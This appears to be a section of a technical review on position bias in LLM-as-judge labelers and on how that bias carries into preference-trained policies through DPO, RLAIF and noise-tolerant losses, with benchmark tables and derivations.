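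The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Accuracy | Flip rate | Right in both | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 59.6% | 74.8% | 22.2% | 3.0% |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 68.7% | 31.8% | 58.0% | 10.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.7% | 19.4% | 65.4% | 15.2% |
| PA-GRPO, verdict only | 75.1% | 14.5% | 69.3% | 16.2% |
| PA-GRPO, reasoning first | 77.6% | 12.0% | 71.7% | 16.3% |

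The paper's main comparison is between the first row and the last, which overstates PA-GRPO's effect. Letting the untrained model reason before judging removes more than two thirds of the difference in flip rate. Ordinary GRPO closes most of the remaining gap, and the cross-order steps lower the flip rate from 19.4% to 12.0%. Training shows its clearest benefit when the judge gives its verdict without reasoning, where PA-GRPO cut the flip rate from 74.8% to 14.5%.

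Training also helped far more than a correction applied afterwards. PriDe, which subtracts an average offset estimated from a small sample, left Llama with a flip rate of 53.8% and an accuracy of 65.6%.

Accuracy and consistency mostly rose together. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested three models on four judging benchmarks. Compared with ordinary GRPO, PA-GRPO improved consistency in all 12 cases and accuracy in 10. In the other two, accuracy fell. Qwen3-8B on RewardBench, for example, became 2.2 points more consistent and 2.4 points less accurate. When the researchers doubled the weight on consistency for Llama, its consistency on MT-Bench rose from 88.0% to 88.6%, while its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.5%.

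The judge's consistency was also partly specific to the kind of swap it had trained on. During training, the first response was always labeled "A" and the second "B", so swapping their positions also swapped their letters. On PreferenceBench, Llama changed its choice on 12.8% of pairs under that swap, compared with 37.2% when the researchers swapped only the letters and 33.1% when they swapped only the positions. A developer who changes the prompt format after training should therefore repeat the swap test.

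### Judges that are consistently wrong

A judge that picks the same response in both orders can still pick the worse one every time. For Llama on MT-Bench, with reasoning both before and after training, PA-GRPO raised the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders from 58.0% to 71.7%, but it also raised the share that the judge got wrong in both orders from 10.2% to 16.3%. Some of those verdicts may count as wrong only because the human label is mistaken, but the same labels were used for both measurements.

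This makes the discarding rule less useful as a check on the labels. Before training, 85% of the pairs that passed the swap test had the right label. Afterwards 81% did, although the developer gets more pairs and more correct labels overall. The share of wrong labels can be much larger on harder material. After PA-GRPO, Qwen3-8B gave the same verdict in both orders on 70.0% of JudgeBench pairs, and more than a third of those verdicts were wrong.

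To find these errors, a developer needs some pairs with independently known answers, or another labeler that makes different mistakes.

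## Whether the remaining bias reaches the trained model

Position bias in the labels can affect the trained policy in two ways, even though the policy never sees the labeler's prompt and writes only one response to each request. If a response's slot doesn't depend on anything about the response, the bias adds noise that makes the labels less informative. If one kind of response appears in the favoured slot more often than another, the labels favour that kind, and the policy can learn to produce it.

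### What DPO learns from each kind of label

At the DPO optimum, the policy's margin (the difference in implicit reward between responses A and B) equals the log-odds that a label favours A. The table gives these margins for a labeler that samples hard verdicts and has an offset of $b = 1$ toward slot 1.

| Content preference $d$ | No position bias | Random order | Flips discarded | A always in slot 1 |
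|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.80 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 4 | 3 |

When the order is random, position bias shrinks the margin but doesn't change its sign. Because $\beta$ scales the implicit reward, a margin 20% too small has the same effect as a $\beta$ 25% too large. Discarding doubles the margin, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by testing the finished policy will therefore offset part of either effect without knowing it, but tuning can't restore the precision lost to noisy labels.

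Training may never reach these target margins. The target is infinite when all the labels for a group of pairs agree, as they do if a program averages log-odds and keeps only the winner. The margin then grows until training stops or other pairs limit it.

The last column shows the second route. If A's source always comes first, the margin is $d + b$. The policy then learns to favour A when the labeler has no content preference, and it learns nothing from pairs on which the labeler prefers B by 1. The last two columns have the same value at $d = 1$ only because $b$ equals $d$ there.

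### When a fixed order is harmless

In online DPO as Guo and colleagues run it, the current policy $\pi$ generates both responses independently. For any two texts $u$ and $v$,

$$P(u \text{ first},\, v \text{ second}) = \pi(u)\,\pi(v) = P(v \text{ first},\, u \text{ second})$$

Each text is equally likely to come first, even if the program always puts the first response it generates in slot 1. A fixed order therefore gives the same expected labels as a random order, and position bias adds only noise.

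Position bias can reach the trained model if a program sorts the responses before labeling, for example by length or by a reward model's score, or if it samples the first response at a lower temperature than the second. In both cases, a response's position is correlated with its text, so the labeler's position bias becomes a preference for shorter, higher-scoring or more predictable responses.

*ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-tolerant alternative to DPO, argues that even and uneven label noise are equivalent in preference data, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. This is true when either response could have come first, but not when the two positions hold different kinds of response, because the uneven noise then always favors the same kind.

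Pairs that compare a new model with a reference model are the clearest case. If the new model's response always comes first, a labeler with a positive offset may label it as better when it isn't. A labeler that favours slot 1 will also tend to confirm the old labels when a developer relabels a dataset that stores the preferred response first.

Position bias can reach the policy even if slot and source are only partly linked. Suppose two sources are equally good, but one of them fills slot 1 in 60% of pairs. With $b = 1$, the labels favour that source 54.6% of the time, a log-odds of 0.19. At the DPO optimum, a preference of $c$ in log-odds multiplies the policy's odds by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Guo and colleagues used, the odds shift towards that source's text by a factor of about 6. Because $c$ is divided by $\beta$ in the exponent, a modest imbalance in the labels can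 become a large one in the policy, although real training usually stops well short of the optimum.

Averaging, discarding and random ordering all stop the offset from following the source, provided it is the same size whichever source comes first.

A fixed comparison response does less harm in reinforcement learning. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) describe a ByteDance method in which a reward model compares each new response with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The reward is the probability that the new response is better, averaged over both orders, so a response identical to the reference scores exactly 0.5. They had found that reward models built from pretrained language models start with a significant position bias, so they trained theirs on both orders of each pair and penalised it for inconsistent probabilities.

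Without the averaging, every new response would get the same offset. The training algorithm subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, which removes most of a constant shift, so responses would keep their ranking, but the differences between their rewards would shrink. With no position bias, a response with $d = 1$ gets 0.23 more reward than one with $d = 0$. With $b = 2$ and the new response always first, the difference is 0.07, because both probabilities are already close to 1. Averaging the two orders raises it to 0.11. Xu, Zuo and colleagues report better results than standard RLHF, but they changed the reward model and the training algorithm together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the averaging contributed.

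### How strongly a policy takes up a preference in its labels

A policy can readily learn its labeler's preference for a kind of response. When Guo and colleagues instructed their labeler to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, though its responses were still better than those of the model before preference training.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) measured the effect of a bias of known size. They signed every response in UltraFeedback with a first name that audit studies associate with women or men and with white or Black people. They then simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured woman-coded names by about 1 in log-odds, the same size as an offset of $b = 1$. DPO raised the probability of woman-coded names from 50% to 96% in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and from 47% to 97% in Llama 3.1 8B.

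An ordinary offset could therefore have a large effect if the favoured slot always held responses with some visible trait. But a name in a fixed place is about the easiest trait a policy could learn, and other traits don't always transfer. In MultiPref, human labels favoured longer responses and responses with Markdown formatting about equally, with log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98. DPO made the small Qwen model's responses 96 tokens longer on average, but raised the share with Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs. How much a policy would pick up the style of whichever source came first probably depends on how easily it can tell the two sources apart and imitate one of them.

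### A strongly biased labeler in RLAIF

No published study appears to have varied only the labeler's position bias and measured the effect on the trained policy. Xu, Liu and colleagues write that shuffling the responses while collecting rewards also reduces position bias in policy training, but their evidence is that the judge's accuracy stayed stable.

The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained one summarization policy on labels from PaLM 2 L (flip rate 18%) and another on labels from PaLM 2 XS (56%), averaging both orders in each case. In a separate test, they used PaLM 2 L with a basic prompt and with a detailed one that asked for written reasoning. The baseline in the table is the model before reinforcement learning, and the last column adjusts for the policies' longer summaries.

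| Test and labels | Labels agreeing with people | Reward model accuracy | Policy preferred to baseline | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size test: PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| Size test: PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| Prompt test: detailed | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |
| Prompt test: basic | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |

The policy trained with the heavily biased labeler did almost as well as the other. The 3-point gap isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.07$), and it disappears after the adjustment for length. The first and third rows use the same labeler and prompt, but their win rates differ by 4 points, so a different round of training or rating might be enough to produce a 3-point gap.

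Averaging may explain why the small labeler did so little damage. If its averaged labels on the flipped pairs were no better than guesses, its labels on the other 44% of pairs would have to match people's choices 79% of the time to reach 62.7% agreement overall. The same calculation gives 84% for the large labeler, so under this assumption the small labeler matched people's choices nearly as often when order didn't decide the verdict. Soft labels may have helped too, since an averaged label near 0.5 barely favors either response.

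This doesn't show that position bias is harmless. The two labelers differ in ability as well as bias, and Lee and colleagues did not train a policy on the small labeler's verdicts from only one ordering of each pair. Such a policy might have done much worse.

Neither agreement with people nor reward model accuracy reliably predicts which policy will be better. In the prompt test, the detailed prompt's labels agreed with people only 1.9 percentage points more often than the other prompt's. Yet when human raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after the adjustment for length. This might mean that small improvements in labels matter a great deal, but the reward model behind the better policy was the less accurate of the two, and in the size test a 15-point difference in agreement barely changed the result.

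The prompt test doesn't isolate position bias either. The detailed prompt changed the criteria and added reasoning, and Lee and colleagues published flip rates only for that prompt. They also caution against drawing a general conclusion from a comparison of two policies.

### Experiments with wrong labels

There is much more evidence on label noise in general. To use it, one has to know what kind of noise position bias produces. Under the random-order rule, the bias has the same average effect on a pair's labels as reversing some share $\eta$ of an unbiased labeler's verdicts. With $q$ as the share of random-order labels that favour A,

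$$\eta = \frac{\sigma(d) - q}{2\sigma(d) - 1}$$

| Content preference $d$ | Equivalent reversals, $b = 1$ | Equivalent reversals, $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 10.7% | 29.0% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 10.0% |

The noise is heaviest on close pairs. With greedy decoding, all of it falls on pairs where $|d| < |b|$.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested whether the distribution of the errors matters. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used them to label pairs of responses from a much smaller model, T5-Large. They then added errors in three ways:

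- Uniform noise reversed every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise chose the better response with a probability that rose with the difference in score, so most errors fell on close pairs.
- Gaussian noise added a random error to each response's score before comparing them, which also concentrates the errors on close pairs.

Researchers trained policies with DPO at error rates from 5% to 50%, repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times, and measured how often the policy's responses scored higher than the original model's.

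At the same error rate, the three kinds of noise were about equally harmful. The error rate itself mattered much more. Raising it by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the policy beat the original model more than half the time.

These results suggest that position bias in a good labeler does limited harm when the order is random. The flip rate overstates the number of errors that the bias adds, because the labeler's content preference would often have been wrong on close pairs anyway. Suppose a deterministic labeler flips on 25% of pairs, and its content preference would pick the better response on 60% of those. With random ordering, it picks the better response on 50% of them, so the share of correct labels across all pairs falls by only 2.5 percentage points.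 If the total error rate stays below 30%, Gao and colleagues' results imply a loss of at most about 2.5 points in win rate. A few more points of noise could do more harm with a weak labeler whose other mistakes already make 40% of labels wrong.

The kind of noise does affect whether filtering helps. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs with a small difference in true score. This helped against stochastic and Gaussian noise, even when it removed more than half of the data, but not against uniform noise, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate as before. Such a filter should also help against noise from position bias, which also falls mostly on close pairs. A developer would benefit less than Gao and colleagues did, though, because they selected pairs using the true scores, which a developer doesn't have.

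Those experiments used small policies and judged them with the same reward model that had defined the correct labels. Later experiments with newer models and other measures also found that uniform noise hurts DPO. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the share of preference pairs that the DPO-trained model ranked correctly fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of reversed labels rose from 0 to 40%. With Dr. DPO, a loss the paper introduced to reduce the influence of unreliable pairs, it fell from 66.2% to 58.8%.

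### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, compared several noise-tolerant losses, including their own, UDPO. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on datasets that already contained some errors, after reversing 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. GPT-5 judged each trained model's responses against those of the model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model won.

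| Loss | Dialogue: 0% | Dialogue: 20% | Dialogue: 40% | Summaries: 0% | Summaries: 20% | Summaries: 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

Reversing the first 20% of labels lowered DPO's score by 5 to 8 points, and reversing the next 20% lowered it by another 8 to 11. The noise-tolerant losses dropped much less. But on summaries they were already far ahead of DPO with no labels reversed, and so was IPO, which scored 86.5% even though it wasn't designed for noisy labels. Part of their advantage therefore probably comes from something other than noise correction, such as less overfitting.

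The benefit also depends on the dataset. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and found Dr. DPO only slightly better than DPO, at 65.8% against 65.4%. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same dataset and found that Dr. DPO did worse than DPO on five of seven test sets.

UDPO replaces the DPO loss for a pair with margin $m$ by

$$-\log \frac{e^{m} + a}{e^{m} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

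where $\eta$ is the assumed share of reversed labels. At $a = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. With a positive $a$, the gradient fades when the policy strongly disagrees with a label, whereas DPO's gradient is largest there. A wrong label on a clear pair therefore has little effect once the policy has learned to recognise the better response.

In the running example, where 69.0% of labels favour A, setting $\eta = 0.088$ moves the best margin from 0.80 to 1, which exactly undoes the position bias. No single value works for every pair, because the equivalent share of reversed labels depends on the quality gap. Wang, Liu and colleagues advise choosing a high value when the true one is unknown, and prove that this is safe if one response is always better and an error-free annotator would always choose it. On close pairs, where a good annotator would be uncertain, a high value makes the policy overconfident.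 With $\eta = 0.2$, the best margin in the example rises to 1.5, and with $\eta = 0.4$ it has no upper limit.

### Using the recorded order

A developer who logs which response came first can correct for position bias more precisely. Ferrara and colleagues' BA-DPO method gives each annotator a bias parameter for a trait that the developer names in advance. The loss adds this parameter to the margin when only the winner has the trait, and subtracts it when only the loser does. Training fits the parameters along with the policy, so they can account for part of the labels that the policy would otherwise have to fit.

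In the experiment with signatures, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift DPO had caused. On MultiPref, it removed about half the increase in length. It doesn't correct shifts in traits the developer hasn't named.

Ferrara and colleagues did not apply the method to position, but the slot fits the same loss:

$$-\log \sigma(m + b\,s)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the winner was in slot 1 and −1 if it was in slot 2. In the running example, this loss is lowest at $m = 1$ and $b = 1$, so the policy learns the labeler's full content preference from one call per pair. If the offset varies between pairs, some of the noise stays in the labels.

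The order also has to be random. If one source always comes first, then, as with length earlier, the labels determine only the sum $m + b$, and every way of splitting it between $m$ and $b$ fits them equally well. Ferrara and colleagues prove the equivalent result for any trait that all annotators favour.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

A small set of human labels provides the missing information, and it can correct biases that follow the response as well. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine a large AI-labeled set with a small set that has both human and AI labels. Their first method, DDPO, estimates the labeler's effect on the DPO loss from the small set and subtracts it:

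$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large}} - \bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}}^{\text{small}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}^{\text{small}}\bigr)$$

If a different model wrote the responses in the small set, the method also weights each pair by how likely the model behind the large set would be to write those two responses.

The two losses in brackets differ only on pairs where the labeler and the person disagree. On such a pair, the difference is $-m$, where $m$ is the policy's margin in favour of the labeler's choice. Subtracting it pushes the policy towards the human choice with the same force however far the policy has moved. The correction is right on average, but a small human-labeled set could make it noisy. The AI labels in both sets must also follow the same order rule, or the correction will measure a different position bias from the one in the training data.

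Xia and colleagues tested their methods on sentiment, summaries and dialogue. They report better results than they got by simply mixing the two kinds of label, and performance close to that of a policy trained entirely on human labels. Because the methods correct every kind of labeler bias together, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from correcting position bias.

Their second method, DIPO, needs more care with order. It trains the policy to win comparisons against a reference model, using the AI labeler's estimate of how often the policy wins and a correction from the human-labeled set. The correction formula counts each human-labeled pair twice, the second time with the roles of the two responses exchanged. It assumes that this exchange turns a win probability of $p$ into $1 - p$, which isn't true for a labeler with position bias.

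Suppose $b = 1$, the policy and the reference model are equally good, and the policy's response always comes first. The labeler then estimates that the policy wins 73% of the time. The correction estimates zero bias because the two roles cancel, so the figure stays at 73% when it should be 50%. An error that is the same for every policy wouldn't change which one the method prefers, but a large offset pushes the win rate toward 100% and makes differences between policies hard to detect. If the labeler compares the policy with the reference in both orders and averages the results, the estimate returns to 50%.
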